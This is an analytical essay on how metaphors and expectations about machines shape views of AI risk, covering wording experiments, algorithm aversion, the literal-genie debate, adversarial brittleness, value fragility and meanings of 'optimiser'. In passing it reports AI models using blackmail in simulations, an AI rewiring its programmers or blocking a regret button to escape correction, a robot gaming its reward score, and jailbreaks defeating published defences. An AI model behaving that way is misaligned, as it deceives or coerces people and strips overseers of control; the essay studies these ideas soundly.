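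An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect without showing whether the effect is absent or the study was too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data, if the wording has no effect) / P(data, if it has some effect)

For loss of control, the Bayes factor was 7.1, meaning the data were about seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of 88 per cent (7.1 / 8.1). By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, the data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

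These numbers depend on the size assumed for "some effect". Hou and colleagues assumed that a real effect would typically be around an eighth of the scale's length, or half a point on a five-point scale. Their results are good evidence against effects of that size but much weaker evidence against smaller ones. When they halved the assumed size, the loss-of-control factor for recommendation systems fell from 4.9 to 2.6, which is inconclusive. For language models alone, the factor for the same outcome was inconclusive even under the original assumption, at 1.9. The experiment could have missed an effect as small as the average found for metaphors about other subjects.

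The other 97 participants read about the dangers of AI. Their packet included a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on models that used blackmail in simulations. Their average view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37. None of the other 11 outcomes clearly changed.

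The text about AI's dangers didn't clearly increase fear of losing control, probably because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after. The earlier statements were fairly mild, for instance that AI can influence opinions, while the later ones were stronger, for instance that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, but by only 0.14 points among readers of the dangers text, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The text may well have made people more worried than they would otherwise have been, although Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison. The subject of the articles also seems to have mattered more than the verbs, since agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems.

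Reading a few articles about the dangers of AI shifted some opinions about it, so it is less likely that the verbs failed to shift opinions only because those opinions were fixed. This doesn't show that facts persuade people better than metaphors do, because the articles also contained comparisons, including one between AI and nuclear weapons.

A single session also can't reveal the effect of years of exposure. About 89 per cent of the participants had already used a chatbot, and they had presumably often heard machines described as thinking. Reading eight pages about AI, in either plain or human-like terms, would do little to weaken or strengthen the effect of that exposure. To find a slow effect, researchers would have to vary what people read over months.

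### Blame for bad medical advice

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) found that wording affected only some readers' judgements of responsibility. They analysed the answers of 122 students who had read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the other, which used the passive, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

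On average, the wording made almost no difference. The AI's blame score was 49.9 when the text presented it as the one acting and 49.1 when it did not, and the company's scores were 72.1 and 69.3 respectively. An effect appeared only when Petersen and Almor took experience into account (p = .032). Students who reported little experience with AI blamed it more when the text presented it as the one acting, and more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor suggest that people who already have a picture of how AI works have less need for the one the wording supplies. This resembles the finding that describing telecom fraud as an enemy affected only people who had never encountered it.

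There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The sample was small, and Petersen and Almor did not calculate in advance how many people they needed. They also chose among several statistical models after collecting the data. Half the students rated their own experience at 10 out of 100 or less, so the "experienced" students were hardly experts. When the students rated the company, the wording had a larger effect on those with more experience, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The two versions also differ in substance, since one mentions what Dr. A.I. "knew" about its users and the other mentions the company's data about them.

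Hou and colleagues' much larger sample gives moderate evidence that wording has no average effect on how much responsibility people assign to the AI (a factor of 7.3) or to its developer (6.4). However, their participants read general articles and then judged unrelated cases, while Petersen and Almor reworded the description of the accident itself. Wording may matter more in a news report of a particular accident than in background reading. Petersen and Almor's study gives good reason to test this on a larger sample, with experience planned into the design.

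Other writers have described this research more confidently than the data allow. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, write that how we talk about AI "has a powerful influence on how we think". They cite Petersen and Almor as part of their evidence, without mentioning that the averages were nearly equal. Cheng and colleagues report that calling crime a virus led people to prefer rehabilitation to punishment, although most readers in the original experiment favoured enforcement whichever word they saw. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, warns of a related problem in research on political metaphor, where authors cite experiments from other fields for claims those experiments didn't precisely test.

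### Companions, tools and a chatbot called David

Larger effects appear when researchers tell people what kind of thing an AI is and explain why. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed people either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

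In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 470 people rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who had first watched a video presenting the models as companions gave higher ratings than everyone else. Videos presenting them as machines or tools affected trust and general feelings about the models, but not beliefs about their minds. Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and again found that the companion video raised the ratings. This time, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

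These results are more robust than Petersen and Almor's, but they don't isolate the effect of metaphor, because the videos differed in content as well as vocabulary. A viewer who hears that a language model has intentions, and then reports that it does, may have believed the narrator rather than drawn an inference from a metaphor. The study also measured beliefs about minds rather than about danger, and a system could do great harm without having experiences such as tiredness.

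Human-like product design is further removed from metaphor because it changes the product itself, for example by giving a chatbot a face and a chatty manner. A journalist who calls a chatbot a friend changes only how it is described. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest. The adviser had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly or a mechanical style. The friendly style made the adviser seem more human by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photograph by 0.20, while the name made no difference.

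None of these features had a detectable direct effect on trust. Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk indirectly, by increasing trust. Participants who found the adviser more human-like trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence thought the investment less risky. But these are correlations between participants' answers, and other differences between the participants may explain them. Overall, those who found the adviser more human-like thought the investment slightly riskier (r = 0.10). "Risk" here means the chance of losing money by taking the advice, so the experiment has little bearing on whether human-like design changes how much people fear AI.

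### Judging a model by one answer

People can also reason about AI as if it were human without describing it in human terms. Someone who can solve multivariable calculus problems can almost certainly solve single-variable ones, because people learn the easier subject first. The same inference may fail for a language model, but people may still make it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for the way people extend one observation of a model to other questions.

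They show how such inferences can make a better model worse in use. Suppose that one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic and gives it only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. The user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and gives it all three subjects. If the questions divide equally among them, it gets a third wrong, even though it can answer everything the first model can and more. In general,

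performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f)

Here h(x | f) is the share of model f's work that consists of question x, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 otherwise. Standard tests fix the questions beforehand, but in ordinary use people choose them, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model.

To measure these beliefs, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. If b(x) is the first estimate and b(x | x′) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question x′, the inference is the difference between them:

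Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

People usually did not change their beliefs when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so Vafa and colleagues trained a program to pick pairs that were more likely to produce a change. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of test. The program could predict changes from the text of the questions, so people were generalising in consistent ways. Vafa and colleagues then compared these inferences with what various models could do. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them when mistakes did little harm, but the largest, such as GPT-4, could do worse when mistakes were very harmful, because a short interaction had made people overconfident.

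This study is the most direct measurement available of an inference people draw about AI from a pattern that may not hold for it. Vafa and colleagues liken this inference to how we judge another person's expertise. But they did not ask the same questions about human test-takers, so the study shows what people infer and does not show that the inference comes from their knowledge of humans. Some respondents may have been thinking of other software, or of what they had heard about chatbots. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones tested, so the gaps between what people expect and what models can do may now be different.

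The kind of human trait people attribute to AI matters too. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming on how people take advice from ChatGPT. Participants who credited it with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. Those who credited it with more emotion and feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that "human-like language" is too broad a category. Saying that a model "understands" and saying that it "cares" might have opposite effects on readers, so an experiment that mixes the two could find no overall effect.

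### Analogies in policy and law

Policymakers usually hear competing comparisons for a new technology from companies, campaigners and lawyers over several years, whereas participants in an experiment read one short text. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 comparisons for AI. They describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how we relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) and its side effects (a pollutant). Not all of them are metaphors. AI is literally software, for example, and calling it a driver of catastrophic risk is a factual claim that may be true or false.

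Maas describes five stages at which such comparisons can affect policy:

1. **Invention and investment.** In the 1950s, Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of humans with machines. Soviet researchers came to treat computers as aids to thought and did less work on machines that think.
2. **Research on a technology's effects.** The comparison of computer code with legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society.
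3. **The political agenda.** Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots".
4. **The framing of policy.** Officials who regard AI as a product tend to turn to product-safety law, which may overlook dangers that arise while developers are still building a system.
5. **Legislation and court rulings.** Judges often extend existing law to a new technology by finding something similar that the law already covers.

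In lawsuits against the makers of image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the plaintiffs called these systems "sophisticated collage tools" that combine compressed copies of the pictures used in training. A collage contains pieces of other people's pictures, so the comparison suggests that a generator does too. The literal claim is that the model stores copies of the training images and makes its output from them. The comparison adds nothing to the plaintiffs' case, whether or not that claim is true.

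Critics of the comparison replied that current models don't store such copies. They instead compared the model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Measuring a picture isn't copying it, so on this view copyright law either doesn't cover training or permits it as fair use, an exception in US law. But this comparison also introduces the assumption that nobody could rebuild the pictures from what the model retains. Engineers can test whether training images are recoverable from a model. A judge would still have to decide what legally counts as a copy, but could base that decision on facts about image generators.

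In law, a comparison can have consequences even if it doesn't affect how anyone pictures AI, because legal categories have rules attached. US law protects online services from liability for content that their users post. Maas points out that a chatbot might share some of this protection if courts treat it as a kind of search engine, but probably not if they treat it as the author of its own text. Courts are supposed to ask which existing category a new thing resembles in the relevant respects. They would be wrong to choose a category because of a likeness unrelated to the rule's purpose.

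None of Maas's examples establishes that a metaphor changed a decision. The Soviet rejection of thinking machines was part of a wider campaign against American science, which might have had the same result without the metaphor. Court rulings are better evidence because judges write their comparisons down. In the 2000s, US courts analysed search engines by analogy with newspaper editorials. But a judge may reach a conclusion on other grounds and then choose an analogy that supports it. To isolate the metaphor's effect, we would need similar cases in which judges heard different analogies, or an experiment with officials making realistic decisions.

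The same gap affects the Washington think tank Brookings's argument about accountability in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026). Writing "AI makes a decision" in a law treats two events as one, because a program produces an output and a person or institution then acts on it. Brookings recommends keeping "decide" for people and institutions, and using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for the systems. A statute should specify which contractor uses a face-matching program, who developed it, which data they trained it on and what threshold it uses, rather than use the phrase "AI verifies identity".

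This is sound drafting advice whether or not the wording changes how readers think about AI. If a law does not name a responsible party, lawyers can dispute who that party is, even if no reader thinks of the program as a person. Brookings also claims that human-like language makes the companies behind AI seem less responsible, but Hou and colleagues' results count against this, at least for a single session of general reading. Brookings gives no example of a decision that the wording changed, and notes that many state laws already specify who must test and monitor AI systems.

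Brookings goes further and calls it a misconception that AI systems are beyond human control. Careful wording can't establish that people control them. Gradient descent sets a network's numbers, so a trained model may behave in ways that nobody at the company chose. A legislature can still hold the company liable, as it can for a defective drug whose side effects nobody intended. But a reader who infers from "the company is responsible for what the model does" that the company controls what the model does is also drawing an unsupported inference, even though the wording doesn't liken the model to a human.

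## The machine as rigid, literal and brittle

People bring expectations about machines to AI even when nobody offers them a metaphor. In experiments, many people expect a computer program to treat everyone the same way and to keep repeating its mistakes. Similar expectations appear in three claims about AI risk: that a powerful AI would obey orders literally, that its abilities would be brittle, and that a small flaw in its values would ruin everything. The evidence counts against literal obedience and supports much of the claim about brittleness. Whether the claim about values holds depends on how hard an AI system searches for the outcome that scores highest.

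### What people expect of an algorithm

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people resist medical care from AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. The resistance was stronger among people who thought themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision. The resistance also depended on the human and the AI having equal records, since people preferred the AI when they knew it performed better.

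Another common belief is that algorithms cannot learn. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found this given as a reason for avoiding algorithms in writing from 1979, but noted that most writing on the subject relied on anecdote. Experiments have since supported this explanation. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven studies showing that people avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that an algorithm can't learn from its mistakes. Pointing out that it can learn made them trust it more. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five further studies, with 1,167 participants, in which people used an algorithm more when it had a "learning" label. The belief is true of some programs, though, since a fixed formula never learns, and correcting a chatbot in conversation does not usually change the numbers in its network.

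*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people in all, on whether people who see one algorithm fail expect others to fail too. In one, participants read that Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They were told that either an algorithm or a person had made the decision, then rated how likely another of the same kind, doing the same work in Kentucky, was to get it wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A similar experiment with people from computing and high-tech fields found almost the same gap.

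People may have given those ratings only because they consider algorithms less accurate in general. To test this, Longoni and colleagues told all 502 participants in another experiment that 35 to 40 per cent of unemployment-benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained (5.44 against 4.77), and it was no smaller among people who did well on a test of AI knowledge. Participants also rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46), but they did so after judging the second algorithm, so they may have been justifying their earlier answer. In a separate experiment, the original gap disappeared when the text emphasised that the algorithms differed from one another, which is better evidence that perceived similarity causes the gap.

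Inferring from one algorithm's failure that another will fail can be an error, depending on the algorithms. US agencies buy or build their systems separately, so a failure in one state's system is weak evidence about another's. But two copies of the same program will normally make the same mistake when given the same input and settings, whereas two clerks might not.

The psychologist Nick Haslam suggests in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (2023) that people see AI as rigid because earlier tools did not adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this view has a much older source, a tendency to divide the world into animals and objects. Some patients with brain damage can no longer recognise animals but still recognise other things, and some have the reverse problem. This shows that the brain handles the two categories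 differently, but it does not show that the difference affects how people think about computers.

Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, asked employees to imagine an algorithmic manager that broke a promise. When the promise was transactional, such as one about pay, employees saw the manager as more rigid if it lacked human-like features. A name or a face does not make a program more flexible, so employees were partly judging rigidity by something unrelated to it.

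### Why one wrong character stops a program

Older software gave people good reason to expect machines to be rigid. A conventional program is a list of exact instructions in a language with a strict grammar. If a programmer leaves out a closing bracket, the program usually won't run. If she types > instead of ≥, a program meant to admit everyone aged 18 or over will turn away every 18-year-old until someone corrects that line. Each rule has its own place in the text, so one wrong character can disable it.

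Some early systems tried to correct for users' mistakes. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell remembers learning to program on a machine with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". After an error, the command tried to work out what the user had intended, and it succeeded surprisingly often.

A neural network runs on conventional software, so a missing bracket in that software can stop it too. But its learned behaviour depends on many numbers at once, most of which contribute only a little, rather than on a list of rules that someone wrote. Suppose a network adds 1,000 contributions of 0.01 each and labels a picture "cat" if the total exceeds 5. Deleting one contribution lowers the total from 10 to 9.99, so the label is still "cat". Likewise, a language model can usually answer a question that contains a spelling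 mistake.

A network usually tolerates small random damage, but not always. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single parameter, out of billions, could leave some language models unable to produce sensible text.

### The genie that obeys to the letter

Some writers on AI risk have seriously compared AI to a literal-minded genie. A 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm compared a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) to a "Golem Genie" that has immense power and recognises only precise specifications. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

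Richard Loosemore criticized this picture in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI told to make humanity happy. It decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure, and ignores their protests. He argued that to be unstoppable, such an AI would have to understand people extremely well, yet still believe that benevolence can mean forcing on them something they violently oppose.

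Loosemore thinks the story depends on a hidden assumption that once the AI has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it consider that its reasoning went wrong. He calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But a superintelligent AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that its designers make mistakes, so it should treat the protests as a sign of a fault. Loosemore predicts that an AI built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

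In 2013, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that the genie knows what we meant but doesn't care. In literal terms, a system can accurately predict what its users would approve of without using those predictions to choose as they would wish. A swindler can likewise predict a victim's wishes without respecting them.

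Bensinger also argued that programmers have to give the first version of an AI its goals before it can understand what they want. A later version may understand their mistake perfectly, he argued, but if it already pursues the wrong goal, that goal gives it no reason to adopt the right one.

This answers the charge of contradiction. "The programmers will hate this plan" conflicts with "this plan scores highest on my goal" only if the system treats the programmers' reaction as evidence that the goal is wrong. Loosemore imagines a system in which the same processes handle knowledge and motivation, so all its knowledge of people also affects what it pursues. His opponents imagine a separate goal component that knowledge does not alter. Each side's conclusion follows from its assumption about how engineers will build the system.

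They also disagree about safeguards. Loosemore proposes that part of the program could check with the programmers before acting. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before asking them. The answer depends on how the check works. If the program is built to maximise approval, rewiring the programmers is one way to get more of it. But a program that can't act until the programmers have agreed can't rewire them to get their agreement, as long as the rule covers every action.

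Bensinger's reply matches Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for rejecting the blind lawn mower, but critics still object to the idea of an uncomprehending AI. In a public debate quoted in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Mitchell discussed an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they are the source of emissions. She said it is a fallacy to think a machine could be smarter than humans in every respect and still not understand why they made the request. She is right, but an AI that understood the request might still not act on that understanding.

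In her column for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell makes a broader argument that does address indifference. She doubts that engineers could build a general intelligence and then insert any goal they liked, because in humans intelligence is deeply connected with goals, values and upbringing. Her evidence from psychology and neuroscience concerns humans, so it is a reason to look for the same connection in AI systems but can't show that it exists there.

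#### What language models changed

The behavior of language models has settled part of this dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett observes that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what people intended instead of what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Anyone who expects a language model to misread orders as a genie does is therefore taking from the metaphor a trait that these models mostly lack.

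Barnett also thinks MIRI should consider alignment, the project of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, easier than it did before. His argument concerns an intermediate task that MIRI had described as difficult, producing an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4 nearly does this, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good. Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected a superintelligent AI to lack an understanding of human values, and he does not argue that GPT-4 cares about those values.

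Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human approval. In his view, the hard part is getting something as complicated as human values into the system's preferences, and predicting approval well elsewhere in the system doesn't do that. Another reply was that an instruction to telephone a stranger and ask what is good would also be short, and nobody thinks this solves the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger would be slow and lack the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

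Barnett quotes an admission from Yudkowsky's side that they had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. This matters for Bensinger's argument about the order of events, because developers now train a model on human writing before shaping its behaviour, so it already has the relevant concepts when they try to give it goals. That removes one obstacle, but the later training could still teach the model to pursue a similar but wrong goal, such as what people will approve of instead of what is good for them.

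It is also unclear how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Vojta Kovarik said that current models do care about what we want, but asked whether they would still care after much more pressure to achieve a goal. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) without additional filters. His question is better than whether the genie understands, because researchers can test it.

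Training can produce something like the genie's literalness. Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network and used a score that rewarded speed and penalised collisions at the front bumper. The robot learned to drive backwards, because training favoured whatever raised the score and the score left out collisions at the back. Nobody had given the robot a sentence to misconstrue, although Quanta Magazine presents the case as a computer misconstruing what someone wanted. The fault was in the score, and a better understanding of English would not have corrected it.

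### Where AI systems are brittle

The expectation of brittleness has more support. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, published by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, a network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After they made a change too faint to see, it identified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

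A simplified network shows how this can happen in a system that tolerates random noise. Suppose that it computes a score by multiplying each number in a picture (x) by a weight (w) and adding the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01, and let someone change each number by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the directions of the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by

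0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03

If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all push the score upwards, and it moves by

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

The second change is no more visible than the first but has nearly 400 times the effect. Real networks are more complicated than one sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for this to explain much of the problem.

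Neural networks and ordinary programs are brittle in different ways. Almost any random typing error can break a program, but a network may cope with thousands of random errors and still fail on one that somebody has searched for. People will therefore often be wrong if they expect an AI system to break down whenever conditions change slightly, or if they conclude from its good ordinary performance that it can withstand an attack.

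Such weaknesses have persisted in much more capable systems. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat the best human players, using a strategy that researchers had found by computer search. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematical problem, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, could more than double the rate of wrong answers from reasoning models. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

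AI ability is also uneven by human standards. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That September, the best of eleven models tested on ClockBench read the time correctly from 13 per cent of pictures of analogue clocks, compared with 89 per cent for people. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported a score of about 50 per cent for the leading model. The gap had narrowed considerably within months, so a particular weakness is a poor guide to what later models will be unable to do.

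People tend to read too much into such results. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that people treat a failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one that humans find hard, as highly informative about an AI's overall performance. They therefore judge a model generally incompetent when it misreads a clock and generally brilliant when it earns an Olympiad medal. As in the calculus example, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model.

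Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a robotic arm contains no blood, but it won't fail in the way a human arm without blood would. Testing is a better guide to where a system will fail than knowing which human parts it lacks. Tests do show real brittleness, which may stop an AI system from carrying out a harmful plan but may also let someone get around the training that makes the system refuse to help with one.

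### Are values fragile?

The idea that one small fault can ruin the whole also appears in an argument about values. Yudkowsky made it in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. The argument has four main premises:

1. Human values have many parts, and no simple rule generates them all.
2. Some of these parts are essential, so that a future without even one of them would be worth almost nothing.
3. A mind does not acquire them merely by being intelligent.
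4. A sufficiently powerful AI would shape the future according to whatever values it had.

If all four are true, an AI with almost all of our values could still produce a worthless future. Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that shares nearly all human values but doesn't get bored of doing the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

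Critics have questioned whether boredom is so special, because exploration is useful to almost anything that has to learn. Fruit flies and coast guards, for example, both search in irregular patterns because these are efficient. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient explorer stops once it has found the best option, since it gains nothing by looking further, whereas people go on wanting variety for its own sake. The boredom example makes it plausible that some omissions would be disastrous, but it doesn't show that most small errors would be, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every one would.

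Yudkowsky has also compared values to a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you do not reach someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. This is true of telephone numbers because companies assign them arbitrarily, so the owners of two similar numbers may have nothing in common. Values might not be like this. A person who cares slightly less than you do about privacy would probably create a world you would find only slightly worse. The comparison illustrates what it would mean for values to be fragile but gives no reason to believe that they are.

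Katja Grace offered a different comparison in 2022, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Human faces, like human values, are complicated, and a description in words would leave out a great deal. Yet AI systems trained on photographs produce faces that look real, and they don't usually omit important features such as the nose. If a system can learn faces closely enough, perhaps it can learn human values closely enough too.

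The usual answer is that generating a typical face is different from searching for the most face-like image possible. A generator produces images similar to those it learned from. If we instead search all possible images for the one that a network scores as most face-like, the result may not be a face at all. In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran searches of this kind on networks that recognise objects. They found images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

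Yudkowsky had made a similar point about smiles in an exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which Loosemore quotes. A network might learn to recognise happiness from a million pictures of smiling people. If none of the pictures shows a microscopic smiley face, nothing guarantees that the network will give one a low score, and a powerful AI guided by that score might fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person. It could, but this would help only if that knowledge affected the score. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect smile detector would be a bad guide, because the AI would then fill the galaxy with real smiling faces. The mistake would then be the designers' choice of concept, since the network would have learned it correctly.

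#### Average error and the error that a search finds

A small example shows why a score can be accurate on average and still be dangerous to maximise. Suppose that an AI system can choose among 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, the true value lies between 0 and 10, and the system's score is wrong by 0.5. The remaining plan is a disaster with a true value of −100, but the system gives it a score of 50. The average error over all the plans is

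(999 × 0.5 + 150) / 1,000 ≈ 0.65

This looks like an accurate score. Now suppose that the system considers some plans at random and chooses the one with the highest score.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing the disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Every row uses the same score, and only the amount of searching changes. A thorough search is certain to select the disaster because the score overrates it so much. Adversarial examples work the same way, except that an attacker does the searching.

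The same arithmetic shows when values would not be fragile. Let V(x) be the true value of plan x and S(x) the system's score, and suppose that S is never wrong by more than e. If x* is the plan with the highest score and b is the best plan, then

V(x*) ≥ S(x*) − e ≥ S(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

If the score is wrong by at most e for every plan, the chosen plan is at most 2e worse than the best one, however hard the system searches. In the example, a maximum error of 0.5 would have limited the loss to 1. Complexity alone therefore does not make values fragile. The argument for fragility holds only if the score is badly wrong for some available option and the search is strong enough to find that option.

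We can rarely rule out such an error, because nobody can check a learned score on every plan that a powerful system might consider. Adding a penalty for bad outcomes may not help either. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a machine called the Outcome Pump brings about whichever future scores highest on its user's wish. Any future in which the user presses its Regret Button receives an enormous penalty. The user reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can press it, so that future avoids the penalty. The Outcome Pump only selects futures, so this failure doesn't require it to misunderstand anyone.

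Grace's comparison is therefore good evidence that networks can learn complicated things from examples, but weak evidence about what happens when a system maximizes a learned score. The reply to Grace shows what a strong search would do, but not whether AI systems search for a maximum at all. If a system chose among plans similar to ones people had already made, its scores would mostly be accurate.

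Developers may also be able to avoid relying on such a score. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that a system pursuing long-term goals with extreme force would be dangerous even if its motives had only minor flaws, but argues that we do not need to build such a system. The aim should be AI that follows instructions safely, which depends most on the AI rejecting options such as deceiving or disempowering its operators. An imperfect motive to reject them can still work, as long as the system is not looking for ways round it. Jailbreaks are a reason for caution, since people outside the system can look for ways round that motive.

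## The optimiser as single-minded

Many arguments about AI risk describe an AI system as an optimiser that pursues one goal and sacrifices everything else to it, as a fanatic would. But "optimiser" is a technical term with at least three meanings, and an optimiser in one sense can produce a network that is not an optimiser in the others. Experiments up to late 2026 show that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions) keep to their assigned goals over longer and longer tasks, but also that they often fail erratically. Neither result establishes that an advanced AI would be single-minded, although several of the most serious arguments about risk do not depend on this.

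### Three meanings of the word

Engineers use "optimiser" to mean a training procedure, such as gradient descent, that searches for a network with a low error. Programmers choose one from a list of options when they write training code. The search stops when training ends.

Researchers also use "optimiser" for a trained model that does its own searching while it runs. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through options for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares thousands of continuations qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well because people designed it to, but it doesn't qualify because it isn't searching for anything.

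In economics and decision theory, the optimiser is an ideal agent that maximises expected utility. It assigns every outcome o a number u(o), called its utility, and takes the action a with the highest average utility, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

This agent is single-minded by definition, since it will accept any loss that doesn't affect u in exchange for the slightest gain in u. But u can cover many things, such as friendship, privacy and art, so an ideal agent with a rich enough u would not look like a fanatic.

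An argument can slide from one of these meanings to another without anyone noticing:

1. Gradient descent is an optimiser, because it searches for a network with a low error.
2. Gradient descent produced this network, so the network is an optimiser too. **(This step needs evidence.)**
3. An optimiser takes whatever action best serves its goal, whatever else the action destroys.
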